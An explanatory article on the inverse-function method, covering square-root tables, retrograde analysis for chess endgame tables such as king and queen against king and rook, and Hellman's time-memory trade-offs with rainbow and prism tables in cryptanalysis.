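# The inverse-function method in game-playing programs: building, checking and explaining precomputed tables of answers

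## What the inverse-function method is

The inverse-function method answers questions that are hard to work out directly but easy to work out in reverse. A programmer computes the reverse case for everything in a fixed range in advance, stores the results in a table, and then looks up answers as they are needed. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984), a book on machine intelligence for general readers, described the method under that name. Its main example was a chess program that played one type of ending perfectly, in a style that strong players could not follow.

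### Square roots from a list of squares

For example, suppose a schoolchild has to find square roots. Extracting a root takes a fairly involved procedure, but squaring a number takes one multiplication. So the child squares every number that might be needed and lists the squares in order of size, each beside the number it came from: 1 beside 1, 4 beside 2, 9 beside 3, and so on up to 961 beside 31. To get the root of 961, the child finds 961 in the column of squares and reads off 31.

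Because the squares are in order, five comparisons are always enough to search the 31 rows. To find 961, the child starts at the middle row, 256, sees that 961 is larger, jumps to the middle of the remaining rows, 576, and continues through 784 and 900 to 961.

The length of the list depends on the range and the precision. Thirty-one rows cover the whole-number roots of numbers up to 1,000, since 32 squared is 1,024. A range up to a million needs 1,000 rows. Roots to one decimal place need about ten times as many rows, or 316 for the range up to 1,000, and roots to two decimal places need 3,162. The child calculates every row in advance, including those that nobody will ever use.

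Some questions fall between rows. The root of 1,000 lies between 31 (for 961) and 32 (for 1,024), and 1,000 is 39 of the 63 steps from one square to the other. Adding that fraction to 31 gives 31.619, close to the true root of 31.623. Michie and Johnston briefly allow for this method, called interpolation. It is less accurate at the low end of the list, where the rows are proportionally further apart. For example, it puts the root of 2 at 1.33 instead of 1.41. Interpolation works only because roots change smoothly. In chess, shifting one piece by one square can turn a win into a draw, so a chess table needs a row for every case.

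A function pairs each item in one set with exactly one item in another; squaring pairs 31 with 961. Its inverse goes backwards, from 961 to 31. The inverse is a function only if no two items share a result. Squaring meets that condition only if negative numbers are excluded, because −31 also squares to 961. When several items share a result, they all have to go in a single row of the table. The hard direction is the question the user asks (the root of 961), and the easy direction is the reverse question, which is quick to compute (the square of 31).

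A function is distinct from the means of finding its values. Michie insisted on this in a 1968 article, which Popplestone (1998) summarises and quotes at length in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*. On Michie's account, a function such as the factorial is distinct from both the rule that computes it and a list of factorials. A computer could therefore keep both a "rule part" and a "rote part", and use whichever was quicker at the time. In Michie's scheme, each use of the rule adds an entry to the rote part, so the table fills up as questions arrive. In the inverse-function method, the table is complete before the first question, and nobody ever runs a rule for the hard direction, so the child with the list of squares need never learn how to extract a root.

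### What a chess position is worth

In chess, each answer in the table is for a particular position. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, defined a position as the arrangement of the pieces together with whose turn it is. For full chess, Shannon also included whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since a capture or a pawn move. This history determines whether certain special moves are legal and whether a player may claim a draw. In endings with a few pieces and no pawns, the arrangement and the turn are most of what matters.

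Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end. Every position therefore has a game value of won, drawn or lost under perfect play, in which neither side ever makes a move that worsens its own result. Shannon imagined two perfect players sitting down to a game, looking at the board, and then either one resigning or both agreeing to a draw. For practical purposes, this is only an existence theorem, because it gives no workable way to find the value.

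The reasoning behind the value is called minimax. In an example position, White is to move and has three moves, A, B and C. Black has two replies to each, and every reply ends the game. A White win scores +1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

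Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each move is worth the smaller of its two scores. White then chooses the move with the largest of these values, which is B, so the position is a draw. White can win after move A only if Black makes a mistake. In longer games, the same two steps alternate back from the finished positions. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes this as values being "backed up" the tree.

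A few games don't need a table because a formula shows whether a position is won or lost. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. To apply the formula, you write the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so that position is lost. Shannon knew of no such formula for chess and thought there probably never would be one.

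Without a formula, one way to find a position's value is look-ahead, which means searching through the possible continuations until the games end. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes some 10^120 lines of play from the opening position. A program therefore has to stop early and use estimated scores instead of real results. In Shannon's example tree, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with estimates of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

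Shannon also considered the opposite approach, a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every possible position. This was equally infeasible, because it would need roughly 10^43 entries. There are still far fewer positions than lines of play, because many lines pass through the same position.

### Finding the answers backwards

Ken Thompson made use of that gap. Thompson worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and is best known as the father of the Unix operating system, which earned him the Turing Award among other honours (Haworth and Heinz, 2001, *ken*). Much of his other work was on chess. Belle, a chess machine he built with Joe Condon, relied on look-ahead and won the North American computer championship five times. His endgame tables instead stored precomputed answers. According to Cox (2008), in *Play Chess with God*, Thompson's key insight was that when only a few pieces are left,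 there are relatively few positions, even though there may still be a great many sequences of moves. Michie and Johnston put the number of positions with king and queen against king and rook at four million.

Suppose White is the stronger side, and let d(P) be the number of moves White needs to force checkmate from position P against the best defence. Working out d(P) for one given position may mean searching dozens of moves ahead. It is easier to start from a value of d and find all the positions that have it, which is what the inverse-function method does. To find the positions with d(P) = 1, a program can list every checkmate and take back White's last move. Each later set, starting with d(P) = 2, then follows from the one before.

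A small example with king and rook against king shows the steps. Letters a to h name the columns, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows. A rook moves any distance along a row or column. A king moves one square in any direction, but never onto a square the enemy attacks.

| Status | White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | b6 | c8 | a8 | Black | The rook attacks the king, which has no safe square |
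| White mates in 1 | b6 | c1 | a8 | White | Rook to c8 gives the position above |
| Black loses in 1 | b6 | c1 | b8 | Black | The only legal move is king to a8, the position above |
| White mates in 2 | b6 | a1 | b8 | White | Rook to c1 gives the position above, and no quicker mate exists |

White wins from any position where at least one move reaches a lost position for Black, but Black is lost only if every legal move loses. If the rook in the third row stood on h1 instead of c1, the black king could also go to c8, where White has no immediate mate. That position would not yet count as lost, even though one of Black's moves leads to a mate in one. *Retrograde Analysis*, a tutorial on building such tables, calls the positions reached by taking back a Black move only "potentially" lost until a check of Black's other moves confirms the loss. These conditions are minimax again, with "at least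 one" corresponding to White's maximum and "every" to Black's minimum.

The work stops when a round produces no new positions. White cannot win from any legal position still unmarked. The builder then stores each position with its number, so a program can answer the hard question by looking up the position. The Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2002) describes the result as a perfect evaluation function, one that maps each position to its exact value.

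Michie and Johnston's own account is looser than this. In it, the program takes every position and works out "what the best-move predecessor would have been", as though it selected one earlier position each time. In Thompson's published algorithm, as summarized in Chess Programming Wiki's *Retrograde Analysis*, the program generates all the predecessors without selecting a best move. Best play follows from the order in which positions enter the sets, since the program marks positions that White can win in three moves before it reaches the wins in four.

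The idea is older than Thompson's program. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, finds its mathematical justification implicit in a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo and credits the modern technique to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman (1964), in *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, outlined how existing computers could solve most endings with only kings and pawns, and probably all of checkers. People had even done some of this work by hand. In 1900 the Latvian chess writer Friedrich Amelung published rough counts of the positions in one four-piece ending that White could win in 2 to 5 moves, 5 to 10 moves and so on. He mentioned that the mathematician Theodor Molien already had exact counts for each number of moves in a four-piece ending. Stiller looked for Molien's full results but found no evidence that anyone had published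 them.

### Two kinds of inversion

Michie and Johnston use the same name for the list of squares and Thompson's table, but the two are inverses in different senses. Squaring is easy, so to get its inverse the child squares every input and files each input under its square. The rows are independent, so a mistake in squaring 30 would not affect the entry for 31, which is filed under 961.

In chess, users want d, the function from a position to the number of moves it needs, but nobody has a fast rule for computing it. The program instead computes the inverse of d, which maps a number of moves to the set of positions that need that many. It then reverses the result so that users can look up a position and read off the number. A mate in 20 depends on a mate in 19, which depends on a mate in 18, so a mistake in an early set can spread into all the later ones.

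In chess, the method saves work by starting from positions whose results are already known and settling each position once, however many lines of play run through it. Taking back a move is no easier than making one. The child's table of squares saves work for a different reason, which is that multiplying is simpler than extracting a root. Anyone who wants to use the method on a new problem has to know which of the two savings is available. The book's other worked case, a table for diagnosing heart rhythms, resembles the table of squares because its builders computed results forwards and filed them by output.

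### What the book claims for the method

Michie and Johnston claim that a program using a table of this kind can play superbly. Their evidence is a 1977 demonstration in Toronto, where two International Masters failed to beat Thompson's program from positions that were theoretically won for them.

The other claim is that the result is "inscrutable to human users", meaning that it gives right answers without reasons a user could understand or dispute. When the masters wanted to know the program's strategy, they could be told only that the move was in the table. The rows held no goals, threats or plans, which chess players use to explain moves to one another. Explaining how a row was derived would not have helped much either, because the explanation would have consisted of more rows.

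The book overstates the problem by presenting it as a drawback of the technique in general. A list of squares is easy to understand, and a user who doubts that the root of 961 is 31 can check by multiplying 31 by 31. Michie and Johnston themselves say that users of the heart-rhythm table could readily get an explanation of its diagnoses and understand it, because the table came from a model of how the heart works. Thompson's table is hard to understand because its rows depend on long chains of moves for which chess players had no concepts.

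## Deciding whether a problem suits the method

A table is worth building only if the builder can list every case, compute the easy direction quickly and store the results, and if people will ask enough questions to justify the work. The builder also has to decide what a row should hold when a question has more than one right answer. It makes sense to apply the tests in that order, since a problem that fails one needs no further study.

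### The tests

Each case needs a number so that the program can find its row in the table. A poor numbering wastes most of the table. In chess, each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements, nearly all of them impossible. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes a numbering that needs only 8.7 × 10^45 numbers and still covers every legal position. Symmetry shortens the list further. In an ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game value unchanged, and so does swapping the colours along with the side to move, so up to 16 positions can share a row. Kryukov, in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, counts each such group once and finds 125,246,598 positions with four pieces, including kings. With a tighter numbering, however,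 the program takes longer to work out the row number.

The easy direction has to be quick enough to repeat for every case on the list. Squaring a number takes a moment, so a thousand squares take an afternoon at worst. But if an engineer wants to infer the cause of a flood from the water levels it left, and a simulation takes an hour to calculate the levels from each cause, a table of 10,000 possible causes would take almost 14 months of computing. In chess, the computing time stays low because the program reuses earlier results.

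The storage a table needs is the number of rows multiplied by the size of a row. A row that records only won, drawn or lost needs about 1.58 bits (the logarithm of 3 to base 2) if the program packs the rows tightly. At that size, the four-piece positions Kryukov counted would fit in about 25 megabytes. In his count, adding a fifth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 200, and adding an eighth still multiplies it by 90.

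A table is worth building if it will answer more than B/(D − q) questions, where B is the cost of building it, q is the cost of looking up an answer, and D is the cost of answering a question directly. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, worked out such a case for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys. A machine costing about $4 million would spend roughly a year filling its tables. It could then find 100 keys a day at around $10 each, compared with about $5,000 each for trying every key. The machine would save money only if there were more than about 800 keys to find, since 800 direct searches would cost as much as the machine. Once its tables were filled, it could find that many keys in eight days.

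A table can also be worth building when answers are needed quickly. Someone who needs an answer within minutes may accept a year of work beforehand, even for a single question.

The method assumes that the function stays the same. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and an attacker with a table for the scrambling function can look up the originals. A site can prevent this by adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. Each salt in effect creates a different function that needs its own table, and building a table to look up one password is rarely worth the computation.

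The last test is whether one result can have several causes, as 961 is the square of both 31 and −31. Several questions can share an answer without trouble, because each has its own row. Thousands of chess positions are won in five moves, for example, and each has a 5 in its row. When one result has several causes, the builder can exclude some of them, store them all, or store one and accept that the others will be missing from the table. The best choice depends on the use. Someone breaking into an account needs only one password that works, but an engineer who wants to know why a bridge failed needs every possible cause. In a cipher, two keys can turn the same message into the same scrambled text, and the codebreaker has to try both on a second message.

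### The shortest program and the fastest

*A Theory of Advice* (Michie, 1977) approaches the same decision by comparing the shortest and fastest programs that can answer any question with a finite number of cases. The shortest program usually works everything out from the rules, which may take too long, while the fastest looks everything up and may need too much memory.

For chess, Michie estimated that the shortest program would take about 10^4 bits, little more than a kilobyte, because it needs only the rules and the minimax procedure. That program would run for more than 10^90 years. The table would give its answer immediately but would need 10^45 to 10^50 bits of storage.

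The running time goes back to Shannon, who imagined a machine that examined a million variations a second. His own assumptions imply a much longer time, since 10^120 variations at that speed would take about 3 × 10^106 years. Michie assumed a machine a million times faster, which would still need 3 × 10^100 years.

Michie's storage estimate was more accurate. Tromp estimated the number of legal positions by drawing two million numbers at random from the 8.7 × 10^45 in his numbering, and collaborators helped to establish which of the corresponding positions could arise in a real game. About 5.5 percent could, which gives 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error below 1 percent. At 1.58 bits each, they would take 7.6 × 10^44 bits, just under the bottom of Michie's range. A table that used Tromp's full numbering, with rows for illegal positions too, would take 1.4 × 10^46 bits. The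 top of Michie's range, 10^50, now looks far too high.

In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, Michie (1982) calls problems like this semi-hard, meaning that every program that is short enough is too slow and every program that is fast enough is too large. His examples include scheduling transport and managing stocks. Programmers mostly left such problems alone for the first twenty years of computing, partly because they could usually find a human expert who produced acceptable approximations.

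What counts as "too slow" or "too large" depends on the machine and on the user's patience, so a table that was once too large can become practical when storage becomes cheaper. A table of a few million chess positions was impossible in 1950 and easy by 1980. A table for the whole of chess would be so far beyond the limits that better hardware will not make it practical.

Between the two extremes, a program can often store some answers and work out the rest. To count the primes up to some number below a million, for example, a program can test every number up to that point, or store all million counts at 17 bits each. It can also store only some of the counts, start from the nearest stored count below the number, and test the numbers in between. If it has stored the count of 168 primes up to 1,000, it can find the count up to 1,010 by testing the numbers from 1,001 to 1,010. Only 1,009 is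 prime, so the count is 169.

| Counts stored | Storage in bits | Most numbers to test for one question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One for every 100,000 numbers | 170 | 99,999 |
| One for every 1,000 numbers | 17,000 | 999 |
| All | 17,000,000 | 0 |

Storing a thousand counts cuts the work by a factor of a thousand. Whatever the spacing, the number of stored counts multiplied by the number of tests is about a million. This trade-off is possible because each count follows from the one before, an order that many problems lack.

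### Hellman's chains

Ciphers are designed so that two keys differing in a single digit turn the same message into unrelated scrambled texts. Knowing the result for one key therefore doesn't help predict the result for a similar one. Before 1980, a codebreaker facing N possible keys could either try all N for each question or store all N results. Hellman found a compromise between search time and storage by linking keys into chains.

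The easy direction is a function f that encrypts a fixed message under a given key and then shortens the result to the length of a key. In DES, for example, it could drop 8 of the 64 bits. Because the output can serve as a key, the program can put it back into f repeatedly to build a chain of any length. It stores only the first and last values of the chain.

A toy function shows how this works. Let f square a two-digit number, add 1 and keep the last two digits. Starting from 12, the chain runs 12, 45, 26, 77, 30, and the table stores only 12 and 30. To find which number produces 26, the program first checks whether 26 is a stored end. It isn't, so the program applies f and gets 77, which is not an end either. It applies f again and gets 30, the end of the chain that starts at 12. The program then recomputes that chain from 12 until it reaches 26. The number just before 26 is the answer,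 45.

In the example, a result can have several causes. Every number ending in 5 produces 26, but the chain contains only 45 of these. If someone asks for a cause of 5, such as 2, the program gets from 5 to 26, 77 and 30, finds the stored end and rebuilds the chain, but 5 is not in it. Hellman calls this a false alarm and shows that false alarms increase the work by at most 50% on average.

Chains that meet are a more serious problem, because they run through the same values from then on and the later chain adds nothing new. Suppose a table has m chains of t steps each. Each of a new chain's t steps has a chance of about mt/N of landing on a value already in the table, so the expected number of collisions is about mt²/N. Once mt² reaches N, further chains mostly repeat old ones. At that point about 80 percent of the values in the table are distinct, but they cover only about 1/t of all N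 keys.

Hellman solves this by building t separate tables, each with a different way of shortening the output. Two chains in different tables can then share a value without merging. The tables store M = mt chains in total, and answering a question takes up to T = t² steps, t in each of the t tables. Since mt² = N, it follows that TM² = t² × m²t² = (mt²)² = N².

With N = 10^12 keys, the codebreaker can choose m = t = 10^4. That means 10,000 tables of 10,000 chains, so M = 10^8, and a question takes T = 10^8 steps. A different choice of m and t shifts the balance:

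| Method | Rows stored | Steps for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | None | 10^12 |
| Chains with t = 100,000 | 10^7 | 10^10 |
| Chains with t = 10,000 | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| Chains with t = 1,000 | 10^9 | 10^6 |
| Complete table | 10^12 | 1 |

Each row stores two 40-bit numbers in ten bytes, so the middle choice needs one gigabyte instead of the ten terabytes of a complete table. At a million steps a second, finding an answer this way takes under two minutes, while trying every key could take more than 11 days.

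The formula leaves out two drawbacks of the chains. They save storage but don't reduce the work of building the tables, since the program still has to compute about 10^12 values in advance. They also miss some keys. With 10,000 tables, the chance of finding a given key is about 55 percent, and doubling both storage and time raises it to about 80 percent. In a trial with 1,024 keys and 20 small tables, Hellman covered 81.3 percent of the keys.

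Amirazizi and Hellman later showed, in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* (1988), that the usual trade-offs have no advantage over trying every key as N grows, if parallel processing is an option, because the money spent on memory could buy processors instead. If a processor cost no more than a row of memory, the price of 10^8 rows would buy 10^8 processors, which could try all 10^12 keys in 10,000 steps. They propose letting many processors share one large memory. Doubling the money spent on such a machine makes it solve problems four times as fast, which halves the cost of each solution.

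### How far such tables can improve

How much a partial table can save depends heavily on how many causes each result has. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) gives the known trade-offs. For N = 10^12, they are as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Kind of function | Trade-off | Storage and steps when equal |
|---|---|---|
| Every result has exactly one cause | TM = N | 10^6 |
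| Random function | TM² = N² | 10^8 |
| Worst case | TM³ = N³ | 10^9 |

When every result has one cause, chains never meet. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014) explains the simplest example, where f runs through all N values in a single loop. The builder stores every millionth value along with the stored value before it. To find a result's cause, the program applies f repeatedly until it reaches the next stored value, jumps back to the previous one and applies f again until it reaches the cause. The worst case is a function in which a few results have very many causes, so chains keep running into them. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor dealt with this in 1991 by storing those results separately and making the chains avoid them.

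Nobody knows whether the last two trade-offs are the best possible. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that T × M must be at least about N, and no one has improved on this bound for methods in general. For N = 10^12 and 10^8 rows, Yao's bound allows a search of 10,000 steps, while Hellman's tables take 10^8 steps. A better bound will be hard to prove. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) explains that proving a much stronger one, even for methods that fix all their steps as soon as the question arrives, would settle a question about the size of logic circuits that has been open for 50 years.

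Two results from 2026 narrow the gap from the other side. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) reaches Yao's bound for any function, provided lookups are very fast. The limit on T grows like log N / log log N, which is between 7 and 8 for N = 10^12, so the method suits someone who can store a large fraction of the complete table but doesn't want to store the rest. The table can also be updated when the function changes, and it can list all the causes of a result one after another. *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) studies how to list all the causes using smaller tables, and in some ranges it matches the best known trade-off for finding a single cause.

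*Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) improves on Hellman's relation itself. It starts from rainbow tables, introduced by Philippe Oechslin in 2003, in which f changes at every step along the chain. Chains then merge only if they reach the same value at the same step. The drawback is that the step at which a value occurs is unknown when the program looks it up, so the program has to try each step in turn and follow every wrong guess to the end of the chain.

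Prism tables reject most wrong guesses early. The builder adds a compact filter at each of about log N positions along the chains (40 positions for N = 10^12). Each filter tests whether any stored chain passes through a given value at that position. It never rejects a value that belongs there and wrongly accepts at most half of the others, so a wrong guess rarely gets past more than a few filters. Together, the filters take about as much space as the stored chain ends. This gives TM² = N²/log N, up to a constant factor.

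In practice the gain is modest. In tests with N from about a million to 4 billion, prism tables needed 1.92 to 2.95 times fewer steps than rainbow tables of the same size, and both found about 74 percent of the keys. The formula that Naor and Sieradzki fitted to these results gives a factor of about 3.6 for N = 10^12. Even ordinary rainbow tables remain useful to attackers where old systems are still in use. In January 2026 the security company Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, released a set of these tables that recovers the 56-bit DES keys of an outdated Microsoft login protocol, to hasten the protocol's retirement.

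These limits do not apply to chess. The theory assumes that a program can only give f one value at a time and see the output. Someone building an endgame table knows which positions lead to which, and can use those connections.

### Four problems put to the tests

A table of squares is a practical way to find square roots of whole numbers up to 1,000, since it needs only 31 rows. Only whether it saves work depends on who uses it. A schoolchild recovers the effort of building it after a few roots, but a modern processor extracts a root so quickly that a table would gain it nothing.

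Factorising suits the method when the numbers are small. Multiplication is the easy direction, and every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors. For numbers up to a million, the builder can store the smallest prime factor of each in one byte, since each number is either prime or divisible by one of the 168 primes below 1,000. The table takes a megabyte. To factorise 1,001, a program looks it up and finds 7, divides to get 143, looks that up and finds 11, and divides to get 13, which the table marks as prime. The method fails for many of the numbers that protect internet traffic, which are the product of two primes of 1,024 bits each. There are about 10^305 such primes, and so some 10^610 pairs, which is too many to store. Even with Hellman's chains, the table would need more than 10^400 rows.

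The ending with king and queen against king and rook passes every test. Its four million positions are easy to number, and storing the depth of each in one byte takes four megabytes. The table saves a search of dozens of moves every time the ending comes up. Positions with several equally good moves cause no problem, because the table stores the depth and the program can play any move that preserves the fastest win.

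The whole of chess has too many positions for the method, although it passes the first test thanks to Tromp's numbering, and taking back a single move takes as little computation as it does in an ending. A computer that solved 10^18 positions a second would need about 1.5 × 10^19 years to finish, and the results would fill some 3 × 10^30 disk drives of 30 terabytes each.

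## Building an endgame table by working backwards

The backward method that found the mates in 1 and 2 with king and rook is called retrograde analysis. It works for any two-player game that has no chance or hidden information, has a finite number of positions, and counts endless play as a draw. A game with six positions shows every step. The ending with king and queen against king and rook then shows what else a builder has to decide when there are millions of positions.

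### The algorithm

From here on, "won" and "lost" refer to the player about to move. A position is therefore won if one move reaches a lost position, and lost if every move reaches a won one. The program applies these two rules backwards:

1. List every position, and give each one a counter set to its number of legal moves.
2. Mark as "lost in 0" every position where the game has ended in defeat for the player to move. In chess, these are the checkmates.
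3. For each position marked in the last round, generate its predecessors, which are the positions from which one move leads to it.
4. If the marked position is lost, mark its unmarked predecessors as won, since the player there can move to it.
5. If the marked position is won, take 1 off the counter of each unmarked predecessor, since one of the moves there has turned out to lose. When a counter reaches zero, every move loses, so mark that position as lost.
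6. Go back to step 3 for a new round. When a round marks nothing new, stop and call every unmarked position drawn.

The round number is the depth, counted in single moves by either player. A mate in 2 therefore has a depth of 3, because the 2 includes only White's moves.

In step 2, the program has to distinguish checkmate from stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Stalemate is a draw, so the program leaves those positions unmarked.

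In step 3, every piece except the pawn moves the same way backwards as forwards, but the earlier position must be legal. In the mate from the first example, the white king is on b6, the rook is on c8 and the black king is on a8. The rook could have come from any of the seven squares below it on the c-file. It can't have come from d8, because it would already have been attacking the black king from there with White to move, and Black may not leave a king under attack. For the same reason, the white king can't have made the last move, so this mate has exactly seven predecessors.

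### A game with six positions

Two players take turns moving a shared token between six points, A to F. A player whose turn begins with the token on A has no move and loses. The moves from the other points are as follows.

| Position | Leads to | Predecessors | Counter at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nowhere | B | 0 |
| B | A | C, D | 1 |
| C | B | D | 1 |
| D | B or C | E | 2 |
| E | D or F | F | 2 |
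| F | E | E | 1 |

The program needs five rounds, counting the one that marks A.

| Round | Working back from | What happens | New mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A is a finished game | A lost in 0 |
| 1 | A, lost | B has a move to A | B won in 1 |
| 2 | B, won | C's counter falls from 1 to 0, D's from 2 to 1 | C lost in 2 |
| 3 | C, lost | D has a move to C | D won in 3 |
| 4 | D, won | E's counter falls from 2 to 1 | None |

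E and F stay unmarked, so they are drawn. Moving from E to D would let the opponent win, so the player at E moves to F. The player at F can only move back to E, so play repeats forever.

From D, moving to B loses because the opponent then moves to A, but moving to C wins because the opponent has to go to B. After round 2 the program has evaluated only the losing move, and D's counter of 1 keeps it from marking D as lost.

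The program traced five of the game's seven possible moves, once each, and did not need the two between E and F. A program that searched forward from E would go back and forth between E and F indefinitely unless it could recognise a repeated position.

### Why the result is right

Suppose that all the marks up to some round are right. If the program marks a position as won in the next round, the position has a move to one that is lost for the opponent. If the program marks a position as lost, the position's counter has reached zero, so every move leads to a win for the opponent. The new marks are therefore also right. Round 0 contains only finished games, so its marks are right, and it follows that every mark in the table is right.

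Neither player can force a win from a position that is still unmarked when the program stops. The position has no move to a lost one, or the program would have marked it as won. Its moves can't all lead to won positions either, or its counter would have reached zero. Unless it is a stalemate, it therefore has at least one move to another unmarked position, and each player can keep choosing moves of this kind. In chess, a player can end such play by claiming a draw once the same position has occurred three times.

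The order of the rounds also makes the depths correct. The program finds faster wins first, and it marks a position as lost only once every move from it has been shown to lose, so the recorded depth reflects the longest defence.

### Numbering the positions

Four pieces on 64 squares allow 64^4, or 16,777,216, placements if pieces may share a square. Symmetry and the rules about kings remove most of them. The program can always rotate and reflect the board to bring one king onto one of ten squares: a1, b1, c1, d1, b2, c2, d2, c3, d3 or d4. The other king may not stand next to it.

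Six of the ten squares lie off the long diagonal from a1 to h8. With the first king on b1, c1 or d1, the second can stand on 58 squares, and with the first on c2, d2 or d3 it can stand on 55, giving 339 pairs. When the first king is on the diagonal, a reflection across the diagonal leaves it where it is, so the table only has to include squares for the second king that are on the diagonal or to one side of it. There are 33 of these for a1 and 30 each for b2, c3 and d4, which adds 123 pairs for a total of 462.

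The queen then has 62 free squares and the rook 61, which gives 462 × 62 × 61 = 1,747,284 positions for each side to move, about a tenth of 64^4. A few of these are still unnecessary. Some are illegal because the player who has just moved is in check, and 39,396 with both kings on the diagonal are mirror images of others.

Counting positions with either side to move, the total is 3,494,568, which is below the four million that Michie and Johnston give for Thompson's table. Friedel (2018) gives 1.9 million in *How God plays chess*, where he retells an explanation he heard from Thompson. Both figures make sense if the program allows the queen and rook all 64 squares each, even occupied ones. This gives 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 rows for each side to move, or 3,784,704 in all. A programmer with the user name syzygy notes in a February 2026 forum thread, *Ken Thompson's 1996 paper*, that Thompson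 numbered five-piece positions in the same way. Michie and Johnston's four million is therefore probably the rounded total for both sides.

This numbering wastes about 8 percent of the rows on positions where two pieces share a square, but it makes the row number easy to calculate. If the king pairs are numbered from 0 to 461 and the squares from 0 to 63, the row number is 4,096 times the king pair, plus 64 times the queen's square, plus the rook's square. Since 64 is a power of 2, the computer can calculate this by putting the binary digits of the three numbers side by side.

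An earlier table for the same ending, in Ströhlein's doctoral thesis *Untersuchungen über kombinatorische Spiele* (Munich, 1970), was larger. It restricted the white king to a quarter of the board and let the other three pieces stand anywhere, which took 16 × 64³ = 4,194,304 rows for each side to move. Ströhlein did not use the diagonal reflection, partly because it was awkward to program. His count of legal positions, 3,418,928, is slightly too high. It corresponds to 904 placements of the two kings, but the correct number is 903.

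Symmetry can also cause errors when the program uses counters. Suppose all four pieces stand on the long diagonal. Moving a king off the diagonal to one side or the other produces mirror-image positions, which can share a row in the table. Working back from that row, the program finds the original position only once, although its counter included both moves. If the original position is lost, its counter therefore never reaches zero, and the program marks it as drawn. The builder has to treat such positions separately.

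The rules of other games allow further savings. *A Memory Efficient Retrograde Algorithm and Its Application To Chinese Chess Endgames* (Wu and Beal, 2002) deals with a board of 90 points on which some pieces may never leave a small area. The king has nine points, and its two guards share five. Numbering the king and the guards separately gives 9 × 10 = 90 combinations, but only 70 of them avoid putting two pieces on one point, and reflection reduces these to 38. Swapping two identical pieces also leaves the position unchanged, so two horses need only 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 rows instead of 8,100.

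### Why captures need smaller tables first

When the white queen takes the rook, the resulting position isn't in the table, because king and queen against king is a different ending with its own rows. The program can't evaluate the capture until someone has solved that smaller ending.

Bellman explained why a program can solve an endgame in layers, starting with the last and using its results in the layer before it. Captures and pawn moves cannot be undone, so they divide the game into layers that it passes through in one direction only. Within a layer, a piece such as the king can move back to where it was, so positions can lead to one another in circles, and the program has to solve them together.

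Bellman applied this to endings with only kings and pawns. As long as nobody captures or moves a pawn, only the two kings change places, so a layer has at most 64² = 4,096 arrangements, few enough for the computers of 1964 to store. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, so these endings also depend on the endings with the new piece. Bellman assumed that the result would be obvious as soon as a pawn promoted. Because that isn't always true, he claimed his method only for "the great majority" of such endings.

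The number of smaller tables grows quickly. In Chinese chess, a chariot (which moves like a rook) against four defending pieces needs nine of them, one for each way captures can reduce the material. Wu and Beal's whole project required 378 tables with about 35 billion entries.

Ströhlein included captures without testing for them at every move. He used the rows where two pieces share a square, so that a row with the white queen on the black rook's square represented the position just after the queen had taken the rook. Before the main calculation, the program marked each of these rows as lost for Black if the smaller table listed the position as lost. An ordinary step backwards from a marked row then found the position before the capture. The program also found every position where Black could safely take the queen and excluded it from Black's losses at the start, because White can't win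 with a bare king.

A program that looks only for White's wins leaves both Black's wins and the draws unmarked. In one of Friedel's examples, White has a king on b1 and a queen on a1, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on h1. The rook is giving check along the bottom row, and when the white king steps aside, the rook takes the queen. From b1, the king can step to a2 or b2 and then take the rook, which leads to a draw. If the king starts on d1, e1 or f1 instead, it is too far away to take the rook, and Black wins. In some endings, both sides have many wins of this kind, so Wu and Beal calculate wins for both sides in the same run.

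### Which depth to store

The builder also has to choose where the table's move count ends. Depth to mate counts moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion stops earlier at a winning capture or promotion, since a smaller table then covers the position. Depth to zeroing also stops at a winning pawn move.

The choice affects how a program plays. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and White is to move. With depth to conversion, the position has a depth of 1, and the program takes the rook. Black's king goes to c8, and White needs two more moves to mate, for a total of three. With depth to mate, the position has a depth of 2. The program plays the queen to c7, the black king has to go to a8, and the queen mates on a7.

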